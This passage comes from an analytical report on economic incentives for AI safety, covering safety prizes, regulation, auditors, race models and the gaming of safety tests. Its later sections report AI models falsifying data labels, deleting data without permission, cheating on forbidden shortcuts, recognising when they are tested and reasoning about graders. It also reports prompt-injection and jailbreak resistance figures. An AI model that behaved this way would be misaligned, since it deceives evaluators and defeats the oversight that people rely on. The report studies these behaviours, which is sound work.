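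The appendix also leaves open how the regulator would examine the models. It suggests that developers provide either access through a programming interface or the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), with audits and the threat of legal action to deter deception. Bornstein and colleagues cite the Future of Life Institute's index as evidence that a regulator could evaluate the models, but a company can raise its score on that index without making its model safer.

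### When a minimum standard lowers safety

CIRCA treats each model as the work of one developer. In practice, one company often trains a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a regulator that sets a minimum safety level for the second company only. They find that a minimum below the level the two companies would have reached anyway can make the finished product less safe.

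In the simplest version of the model, the general developer invests in the product's safety first, and the specialist then adds to it. Revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, the product's safety reaches 0.50, and each earns a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.38, below its current 0.50. Under the formulas of Laufer and colleagues, the general developer then does best by adding no safety. The specialist must reach 0.38 alone or give up the business, and it complies because doing so costs 0.144 and earns 0.19. The general developer also receives 0.19, slightly more than its earlier profit, without spending anything. The product's safety therefore falls to 0.38.

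The general developer could save money this way only because the legal minimum in effect guaranteed that the specialist would do the work. Without the rule, if the general developer had added nothing, the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25, and the general developer would have earned just 0.125.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak minimum has this effect whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue. In their worked example, the companies bargain over the split after the regulator announces a minimum of 0.49. Safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49, but the general developer gets about 88 percent of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit.

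A regulator can avoid the problem by setting a minimum safety level for each company. If the general developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, the final safety level doubles from 0.5 to 1, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies could not have achieved this by agreement, because once the general developer had invested its share, the specialist would have done better to cut its own. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

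The result depends on customers paying for safety. If they paid nothing for it, neither company would invest in safety without a rule, so a weak minimum could not reduce their investment. Laufer and colleagues also simulate a version in which customers pay for both safety and performance. The effect still appears there when the minimum is just below the unregulated level and applies mainly to the specialist.

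A regulator running CIRCA would have to consider whose models it tests. If it tested only finished applications, the companies that train the underlying models could leave the safety work to their customers. But an application might be dangerous even when its underlying model is safe, so testing only the underlying models could miss some risks.

### Paying private auditors

CIRCA also assumes that the regulator can do the testing itself. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough, and that leaving the task to industry takes decisions about values away from democratically accountable bodies. Under their proposal, the government sets targets, and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators, in effect auditors, to show that the companies meet those targets.

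The auditors then need a reason to look carefully. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, argue that a government bounty for each unsafe company caught would fail, though it seems efficient because it pays only for results. In their model, a careful auditor spends 1 unit more than a careless one and catches 60 percent of unsafe companies, while a careless auditor catches none. Companies see which kind of auditor they face before deciding how to behave. When the risks are neither very low nor very high, they work safely under a careful auditor and cut corners under a careless one.

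A careful auditor therefore finds no violations, so it pays its extra cost and collects no bounty. Raising the bounty from 1.2 to 10 would not help, because the auditor would still have nothing to report.

Bova and colleagues propose "vigilant" payments instead. The government pays every auditor, but takes the money back from any auditor that fails to catch an unsafe company. With companies that adapt to their auditor, the auditor's profits are as follows:

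| Payment | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant payment of 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The vigilant payment only has to exceed the extra cost of careful work, which is 1 here. It must be somewhat larger if careless auditors also catch some violations, because they would then sometimes keep the money.

Bova and colleagues also simulate 50 auditors and 50 companies that tend to copy their more successful peers. Under bounties, auditors become careless and companies behave as they would without auditors. Vigilant payments make careful auditing and safe behaviour much more common, though not universal. Once most companies work safely regardless of who audits them, auditors can save money by becoming careless, and some companies then start to behave unsafely again.

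The case against bounties depends heavily on companies knowing how careful their auditor is before they choose whether to be safe. If they had to choose without knowing, neither side could settle on one course of action, because careful auditing would be unprofitable if every company were safe, and companies would be tempted to cut corners if every auditor were careless. With a bounty of 10, a careful auditor would break even when one company in six was unsafe, so some auditing would continue. A bounty for outsiders who attack released models is closer to this case, because a developer cannot easily tell in advance who will look for flaws or how hard.

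Under vigilant payments, the government can take back an auditor's money only if it discovers the violations that the auditor missed. Bova and colleagues accept that the government must therefore monitor AI companies independently, which requires much of the expertise that private auditors were supposed to supply. The government could perhaps rely on accidents and leaks, or re-examine a few companies at random, but either would miss some failures, so auditors would keep more of their payments while doing less work.

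### Who would pay for the premium, and how much

The value of the premium limits how much extra safety CIRCA draws out, because no developer will spend more on winning the premium than it expects to gain. Bornstein and colleagues mention a $10,000 tax credit as a possible reward, and give the example of a Google model whose release would be worth $3 billion. A developer in Google's position would spend at most another $10,000 on safety to win the credit, which would pay for very little testing.

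Bornstein and colleagues assume much larger rewards in their simulations. The premium's share of a developer's total gain ranges from zero to one half. At the midpoint, a developer that values release at $3 billion values the premium at $1 billion. The 20 percent increase in compliance spending thus comes from premiums comparable to the value of the product. They cap the premium at the value of release because they think a larger one is unrealistic, but a regulator might find even a tenth of that value hard to afford.

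In the uniform example above, developers spend an average of 0.083 each on safety beyond the minimum, while the regulator awards premiums worth an average of 0.167 per entrant. At that ratio, the regulator would have to award premiums worth $2 billion to draw $100 million of extra spending from each of ten developers. If all developers valued the premium equally, they would spend its full value competing for it, and the regulator would need only $1 billion. But it could never get more than a dollar of extra effort for each dollar of value awarded. Publicity might improve on that return, as it did for the Ansari X Prize, if customers noticed who had won.

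Rewarding the winner with faster approval would cost the treasury much less than a cash prize. If a model earned $3 billion a year at a steady rate, a month's head start would be worth $250 million. But the regulator could give the winner a head start only by delaying a rival's model that had also passed, which would hurt the losers and their customers. The regulator would also have to speed up approval without shortening its review.

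Bova and colleagues ask the same question about their payments to auditors, and name taxpayers, AI companies and users as possible funders. Penalties are an alternative. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that buy access to a language model and bear costs when it is unsafe. It finds that audits and fines increase safety investment without extra public funds. These measures also reduce profits and may slow adoption. Fines could not reliably fund CIRCA's premium, because in CIRCA's equilibrium every submitted model passes, so nobody is fined.

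The regulator could instead cover the premiums with an entry fee, which would have to be 0.167 in the uniform example. A developer with *v* = 0.3 expects a profit of only 0.09 from the contest, so paying the fee would leave it worse off than under a minimum standard alone. Only developers that valued the premium above about 0.41 would gain. The fee would drive away some of the entrants that the premium had attracted, and the rest would fund a reward that went mostly to the developers that valued it most.

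## When a safety prize competes with the commercial race

AI developers are already in a commercial race for market leadership. The winner can expect billions of dollars in sales, far more than any safety sponsor offers. The compute and skilled staff that could make a model safer could also make it more capable, so a safety prize has to be worth more to a developer than the same effort would earn in the market.

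### The price of moving effort to safety

Suppose three equally strong developers compete for a market worth $10 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total effort on performance, as in a Tullock contest. Each starts with one unit of effort. If one of them moves a tenth of its effort to safety and the others do not, it supplies 0.9 of the remaining 2.9 units, and its chance of winning falls from 33.3 to 31.0 percent. This costs it about $230 million on average. Moving a hundredth of its effort would cost about $22 million.

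Real safety prizes are much smaller. SafeBench paid out $250,000 in total, so the $230 million loss is 920 times that amount. Even the $10 million Ansari X Prize would cover less than half the cost of shifting 1% of one developer's effort to safety.

A sponsor could, in principle, offer more. Suppose it awards a safety prize according to each developer's share of the total safety effort, and the developers have fixed budgets and no other reason to work on safety. Each developer then shifts effort until another dollar earns the same in either contest, so they divide their effort in proportion to the two prizes. The safety prize would have to be about $1.1 billion to draw a tenth of their effort. A prize of $250,000 would draw $25,000 from a developer with a budget of $1 billion.

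But developers have other reasons to work on safety. An accident can drive away customers, and a catastrophe could destroy everything the winner of the race hoped to gain. Several models of the AI race include this danger, and in most of them developers still take more risk than they would if they could all agree to be careful.

### Why developers cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus *s* is highest wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

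Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s*·*e* more to it than letting a rival win. The lower safety level matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n* when there are *n* teams. Balancing the gain against the extra risk gives

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or full safety if that number exceeds 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If enmity falls to one half, two teams take no risk at all, but five still run a 60 percent risk.

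Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a safety prize, but one is easy to add. If a sponsor pays every team *z* for each unit of safety, the safety level becomes *μ*(1/*n* + *z*)/*e*. With five teams, raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 requires *z* = 0.1. The sponsor then pays 0.15 in total, or 15 percent of what a team would gain from a successful AI. If success is worth $10 billion, the sponsor pays $1.5 billion for a modest improvement.

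Armstrong and colleagues also find that teams take more risk when they know more about capabilities. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, their formulas give no risk if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 percent if each team knows its own, and 42 percent if everyone knows both. Later work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that disclosure usually reduces risk, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. This suggests that publishing capability results alongside safety scores would usually reduce risk.

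The number of competitors may matter more. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed. Beyond a critical market size, they race even though each expects to lose from AGI on average. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

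Below the critical size, giving firms more resources reduces the risk of catastrophe, but above it, more resources increase the risk. AGI arrives sooner in both cases. This matters for a safety prize paid in cash because the winner can spend the money on anything.

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, are less worried about crowding. In their model, each team bears its own costs, and investing more raises its chance of success. If teams care only about winning, as long as they expect to at least break even, only the most competitive team enters. If the leader instead maximises profit, it invests less, which can leave room for a weaker rival.

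Naudé and Dimitri suggest that governments offer a second prize for useful AI short of AGI, to encourage better research. In an invented example, the leading team invests $4 billion for a 40 percent chance of reaching AGI and winning a $10 billion prize. If a sponsor adds a second prize of $2 billion, which the team can win at most half the time, then under their formulas the team invests $5 billion and its chance of reaching AGI rises to 41.7 percent. The team doesn't choose its level of safety separately in the model, so the extra investment makes AGI more likely without necessarily making it safer. A sponsor that rewards general progress in the hope of better quality could therefore speed up the race.

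### Subsidies, rewards and penalties

A sponsor might also give the winner computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Developers win the race through performance, but a more capable system may be harder to make safe. In the model, *α* measures how fast safety improves with compute, *β* how fast performance does, and *θ* how much each gain in performance reduces safety.

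For identical developers, more expensive compute makes disaster less likely only if *θ* exceeds *α*/*β*. Suppose *α* and *β* are both one half, and developers buy four times as much compute without changing how they divide it. The odds of avoiding disaster double if *θ* is 0 but halve if *θ* is 2, in which case a 90 percent chance of safety becomes 82 percent. Nobody has measured *θ* for frontier systems, so a government cannot use the model to decide whether to tax or subsidise compute.

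Subsidising a single developer can also raise or lower safety. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without falling behind. A smaller one may encourage every developer to neglect safety. Jensen and colleagues find that helping a developer that takes safety somewhat more seriously than its rivals often lowers overall safety. They checked these results by computing many cases but did not prove them. Even so, the results are a reason not to award compute to the safest developer without restricting how the compute is used.

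Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, compare rewards with punishments. In their model, unsafe developers advance faster than safe ones, but an unsafe winner may lose everything in a disaster. Developers tend to copy their more successful peers. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, most developers end up safe without rewards or punishments when the risk of disaster exceeds 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, developers would do better if all were safe, but most end up unsafe. Below 33 percent, they do better by taking the risk. This last result counts only developers' own gains and losses, and people harmed by an accident might disagree with it.

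In this model, a safe developer rewards a safe rival by helping it, for example by sharing staff or knowledge, which slows the helper down. Suppose the help adds 3 units to the rival's speed and takes 1.5 from the helper's. Developers that give such help can then prevail over unsafe ones at any risk above 44 percent. But they do worse than safe developers that accept help and give none, so few of them survive. An outside sponsor could avoid this problem by paying for the help, though the model does not include that arrangement.

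Punishment, which slows an unsafe rival, usually works better in the middle range and can help even when it slows the punisher just as much. But when the danger is low, it can suppress risk-taking that would have benefited developers as a group. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when the danger is clearly high.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

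In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much the commercial prize adds to the risk of catastrophe. In the paper's model, three developers pass through a "takeoff period", which runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. A fixed 5 percent of compute goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so going more slowly usually reduces the risk. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the stakes of all three.

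Arriving a year earlier multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival for the commercial prize by 2.5. When the developers race, each spends half of its compute on capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a rule that sets the same research share for every developer, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the probability of catastrophe falls to 6 percent.

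The calibration is illustrative, as Gan says. He takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. He also assumes that racing developers spend half their compute on research, and adjusts the strength of the contest until that is an equilibrium. The common rule is extreme, since it leaves only 0.06 percent of compute for capability research. If the rule may delay arrival by at most a year, the probability of catastrophe is still 47 percent.

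Catastrophe is more likely when developers race than when they follow the common rule, for two reasons. Developers compete for the commercial prize, and each counts the danger to its own stake but ignores the danger to its rivals' stakes, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The share of the gap due to each depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. Removing the externality first reduces it to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap.

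The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger in effect gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize. Gan therefore reports both orders and their average, and repeats the exercise with a lower risk of catastrophe:

| Contest's share of the gap in risk | Racing risk of 75% | Racing risk of 25% |
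|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

When the risk of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent, impatience and the externality alone would push developers to spend more than half of their compute on research, so the model can account for the race without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so they may be lower than the risk the model should use. But for a reader who accepts them, these calculations give little reason to blame the commercial prize for the race.

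Persuading every developer to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent would be a very good result for a safety prize. Gan calculates that if someone simply imposed that share, developers would raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, taking all the compute that had served customers, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share under a common rule, the probability would be 4.1 percent.

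A contest for new methods might make safety research more productive, which has a similar effect. If each month of safety research yields a quarter more knowledge, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept their old pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements that Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit, so outsiders' discoveries would still help considerably.

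In this model, though, compute spent on customers adds nothing to a developer's payoff. A developer therefore gives up almost nothing by doing more safety research, and Gan has to fix the share of compute that goes to safety because developers who could choose would move all their customer compute there. Real developers need revenue from customers, so they would probably resist a 25 percent safety share much more.

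Persuading one developer to slow down reduces risk less than a rule for all three. If one cuts its research to the level the rule would set, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the total reduction in risk is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. Gan warns that the response depends on the size of the prize, and that rivals may speed up if the prize is small compared with what each developer keeps whether it wins or loses.

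### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to set up internal controls to monitor its models and a team to check those controls, use an independent external auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

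Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race in his model, because each developer gains as much from speed as before. Audits might lead the companies to do more safety research, but the 25 percent case suggests a limit to what the extra research could achieve. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but still leave each company free to choose its pace. The model does not measure how well audits work, so they could prevent accidents in ways that Gan's figures miss.

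The accord also does not require companies to publish their audit results. Customers therefore cannot use them to compare developers, and a company with excellent results may gain little in the market. Publishing the results could lead companies to compete for reputation, but it would also give them a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

### When buyers reward safety

In all these models, a developer gets ahead by being faster or more capable. But customers may prefer a safer product, in which case competition can increase safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* gives the example of a travel agency that uses a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. To reduce this risk, the agency can train the model further on its own data or pay the provider to make it safer.

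The paper treats accidents as a business cost that falls as the model receives more safety training. Suppose two agencies sell similar holidays and each makes a profit of $31.9 million. Under the paper's formula for competing firms, an agency that cuts its cost per sale by a fifth raises its own profit by $24.8 million and lowers its rival's by $7.9 million. The agency would therefore pay up to $24.8 million for the improvement, although the two agencies together gain only $16.9 million. (The example sets market size at $1 billion, initial costs at 0.5 and the similarity of the products at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.)

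Competition thus leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. Gan's developers overspend on speed for much the same reason, since each wants to take business from the others. But unlike the travel agency, which pays for its own accidents, a developer in Gan's model bears only part of the danger it creates.

The provider that trains the underlying AI model may still invest too little in safety, because its safety work helps every agency but it recovers only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates. This suggests that a prize would be better aimed at the provider's safety work than at the agencies' own, which the market already rewards. Minimum safety standards do not have the perverse effect in this model that Laufer and colleagues found, though strict ones may drive the provider out of the market.

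All of this applies to accidents that firms notice and pay for. The paper covers errors such as toxic language and unqualified advice but excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that more safety training never makes the model less useful. Buyers may do a lot to make chatbots polite and reliable, but an agency has little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon.

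### Where a prize could still work

A sponsor gets the most for its money from safety work that also helps sales. In the example of the $10 billion market, suppose a dollar spent on safety improves commercial performance as much as 80 cents spent on it directly. A developer that moves a tenth of its effort to safety then loses only $45 million on average, instead of $230 million. Jensen and colleagues mention self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. But developers may already be doing such work without a prize.

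If all three developers move a tenth of their effort to safety, each still has a one-in-three chance of winning the market. A sponsor could offer to pay only if all of them take part, so that no developer risks falling behind by accepting. Even a modest payment might then be enough. But a developer that secretly moved its effort back would raise its chance to 35.7 percent, a gain worth about $238 million, so the sponsor would need a reliable way to check that each developer kept its effort on safety. Gan adds that agreements among competitors raise questions of competition law, and distinguishes agreements on safety standards or the pace of research from agreements on prices.

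The most powerful option is to make the commercial prize depend on safety. Naudé and Dimitri propose taxing the winner of the race at a rate that falls as its AI becomes friendlier to human interests. In their model, the tax only discourages investment because teams cannot choose how friendly their AI is. Real developers can, so a lower tax would give them a reason to do more safety work. CIRCA's premium of faster approval is a milder incentive that uses market access.

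A regulator could go further and bar unsafe models from the market. Suppose it requires each of the three developers to move a tenth of its effort to safety. A developer that cheats while the others comply raises its expected winnings from $3.33 billion to $3.57 billion if it isn't caught, but wins nothing if it is. Cheating therefore lowers its expected winnings if the chance of being caught exceeds about 7 percent. The regulator needs no prize money, and its tests can deter cheating even if they would miss most of it, unless developers learn to game the tests.

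## Hidden effort and unmeasured safety in learned systems

A developer can raise its score on a safety test by making its model safer or by gaming the test. Economists have studied a similar choice among employees, who divide their effort between work their employer can measure and work it can't.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In 1989, one South Carolina teacher even gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

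### Paying for the measured task

Suppose an employer wants two tasks done but can measure only one of them. If the measurement is exact, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate of pay per unit of the measured task reduces to

*α* = *B*₁ − *k*·*B*₂,

where *B*₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of the measured task, *B*₂ is the value of one more unit of the unmeasured task, and *k* is how much of the unmeasured task the worker gives up for each extra unit of the measured one. If both tasks are worth $10 a unit and *k* is 0.6, the employer should pay only $4. Noisy measurement lowers the rate further when the worker dislikes risk. If the tasks help each other, *k* is negative and the best rate is above $10. Some safety work may be like this, since a team that learns why its model fails one test may also fix failures that no test covers.

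Sometimes it is better to offer no bonus than to reward only what can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder working on someone's house. The homeowner can easily see whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure care and attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. A bonus for punctuality would draw all of the builder's effort into speed, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed fee. This result depends on the builder being willing to do some work without a bonus. AI developers also do some safety work without a prize, because accidents drive customers away, and a sponsor that pays for a narrow score could draw effort away from that work.

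Holmstrom and Milgrom add in a note that an agent may be able to manipulate the measure. The employer should then weaken the incentive, to balance the genuine work it encourages against the effort wasted on manipulation.

An invented example shows how a prize can do both. A lab chooses an amount of real safety effort, *r*, and an amount of gaming, *g*. The score is *r* + 3*g*, so a unit of gaming raises it three times as much as a unit of real effort. The sponsor pays *b* for each point. The lab also earns *r* from customers who prefer a safer product. Effort of either kind takes up staff time, at a cost of (*r* + *g*)²/2, and gaming costs a further *g*²/2 because the easy tricks run out. The lab therefore maximises

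*b*(*r* + 3*g*) + *r* − (*r* + *g*)²/2 − *g*²/2.

One more unit of real effort brings in *b* + 1, and one more of gaming brings in 3*b*. When *b* is below one half, real effort brings in more and the lab does no gaming. Above one half, the lab's best choice is *g* = 2*b* − 1 units of gaming and *r* = 2 − *b* units of real effort, until real effort reaches zero at *b* = 2.

| Prize per point (*b*) | Real effort (*r*) | Gaming (*g*) | Score |
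|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

A modest prize raises the lab's real effort by half. With a prize twice as large, real effort is the same as with no prize, although the score has quadrupled. At *b* = 2, the largest prize, the lab does no real safety work, but a sponsor that saw only the scores would conclude that this prize had worked best.

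The harm depends on how much a unit of gaming raises the score. If it added 2 points instead of 3, real effort would rise to 2 and stay there however large the prize became. So a sponsor needs to know how easily a developer can raise its score without making its model safer. Contest models usually avoid the problem by making five assumptions: more safety spending makes a system safer, the score samples the harm people care about, the tested system behaves like the one in use, entrants know their own quality, and an entry does not interfere with its own scoring. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 casts doubt on all five.

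### Safety work with side effects

Training adjusts a whole model at once, so a new version can improve in one respect and get worse in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the developer's tests of the model, gives several examples. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 handled questions about biological weapons better than its predecessor but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. When it worked as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic tested, but refused malicious requests least often.

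Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 flattered users much less and gave slightly more discouraging or moralising replies. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's newsletter review of two OpenAI models, quotes OpenAI as finding that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse.

These comparisons do not prove that the safety work caused the setbacks, because developers change many things between versions. But contest judges would have the same difficulty. If they had scored Opus 5.5 only on biological weapons, they would have recorded an improvement and rewarded it.

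Attackers also respond to defences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports testing the model on a fixed set of prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. The earlier models did worse because the prompts were written to defeat them, so the comparison favours the newest model. OpenAI therefore also used adaptive attackers, which read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. If an attacker has *n* attempts, the defence must withstand all of them.

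An AI agent that resists a high percentage of attacks can still be unlikely to withstand every one in a long series. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction placed in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of these attacks in one test, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Astra would withstand 100 in a row 81 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for its predecessor. Over 1,000 attempts, Astra's chance falls to 12 percent. Attackers could do better than this if they learned from each failure, and would do worse if they kept repeating the same trick.

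Spending on safety often helps. Astra did better than earlier models even against adaptive attackers quite different from those in its training. But CIRCA requires safety to rise with every increase in spending, and a developer can't count on that because one kind of safety may fall as another rises.

### Rare failures and small samples

Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses. A judge who runs 1,000 trials has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures, since (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ is 0.905. For a rival that fails once in 100,000 uses, the chance is about 99 percent. The two models would tie with perfect scores in about nine contests out of ten. If each handled 100 million uses a day, the first would fail about 10,000 times a day and the second about 1,000.

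To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below *p*, a judge needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure. That means 30,000 trials for a rate of one in 10,000, and 3 million for one in a million. If one trial fails, showing a rate below one in a million takes about 4.7 million trials in total. A contest can run that many short prompts automatically, but probably not that many tasks in which an agent uses software for hours.

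Recent tests of Astra found failures rare enough to cause this problem. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. A hundred runs were plenty to detect the falsification in Sol, but the same number would have shown none in Astra 84 percent of the time.

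OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff with both models. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better on such tasks. With only 1,000 tasks, however, the expected counts would have been 0.6 and 1.3. If flags occur independently, Sol would then have had no more flags than Astra about 46 percent of the time, and the winner of a prize for the better result would have been almost random.

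The choice of trials matters as well as their number. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A model may refuse a request at first, then comply after the user gradually changes the context.

Judges can find more failures per trial by choosing harder cases, which reduces the role of luck. But the resulting error rates don't show how often users will encounter failures. OpenAI, for example, builds some of its tests from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Hard cases could still rank developers correctly if models that do better on them also do better in ordinary use, but a sponsor would need data from ordinary use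 to check this.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently than it would with a user. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can increase even before a model receives any safety training. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on an early version of OpenAI's o3 model. As OpenAI trained the model to solve harder problems, the share of alignment tests in which its written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, even though the training included no alignment tests. OpenAI repeated the main figures in a March 2026 post.

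OpenAI and Apollo also study a wider habit they call "metagaming", where a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. Later alignment training did not reliably remove it. When the model faced an impossible coding task, metagaming appeared in 62.1 percent of runs before that training and 58.3 percent after. In another test, where the model faced a temptation to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had come to behave well for better reasons or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

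Newer models recognise tests more often. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. This rose to 50.6 percent at Astra's maximum setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. thezvi quotes OpenAI as finding still more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

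Written reasoning probably understates the problem. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model did not always put its awareness of being tested into words. The company has since used tools that examine a model's internal activity. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), these tools connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice or action in 43 percent of Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

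One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line in the prompt stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. A judge who ran the test with the line would conclude that Fable 5.2 cheated about an eighth as often as Fable 5.1, whereas without the line it cheated about three-fifths as often. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and prompts don't usually announce a test so directly.

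Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, measured how often six models respected warnings. All six respected them less often in a test than in comparable real work, with gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

The models often recognised the test but misjudged its purpose. They succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 percent when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately. Still, a sponsor can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model is somewhat worse than its score.

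Models differ in how often they recognise a test and in how they then behave. Unlike an error that affected all entrants equally, which would do little damage to a ranking, these differences may lead a contest to reward the model that best guesses what the judges want. Repeated contests could strengthen the effect. OpenAI notes that developers turn misbehaviour they catch in deployment into new tests and then train models to do well on them, which may favour models that reason about oversight.

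Tests based on real work reduce the problem. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of runs, far below Apollo's figures, though Sol's rate was lower, at 2.8 percent. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. A sponsor would need a developer's private records to run this kind of test, and many of those records contain customers' work.

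### Developers that do not know their own quality

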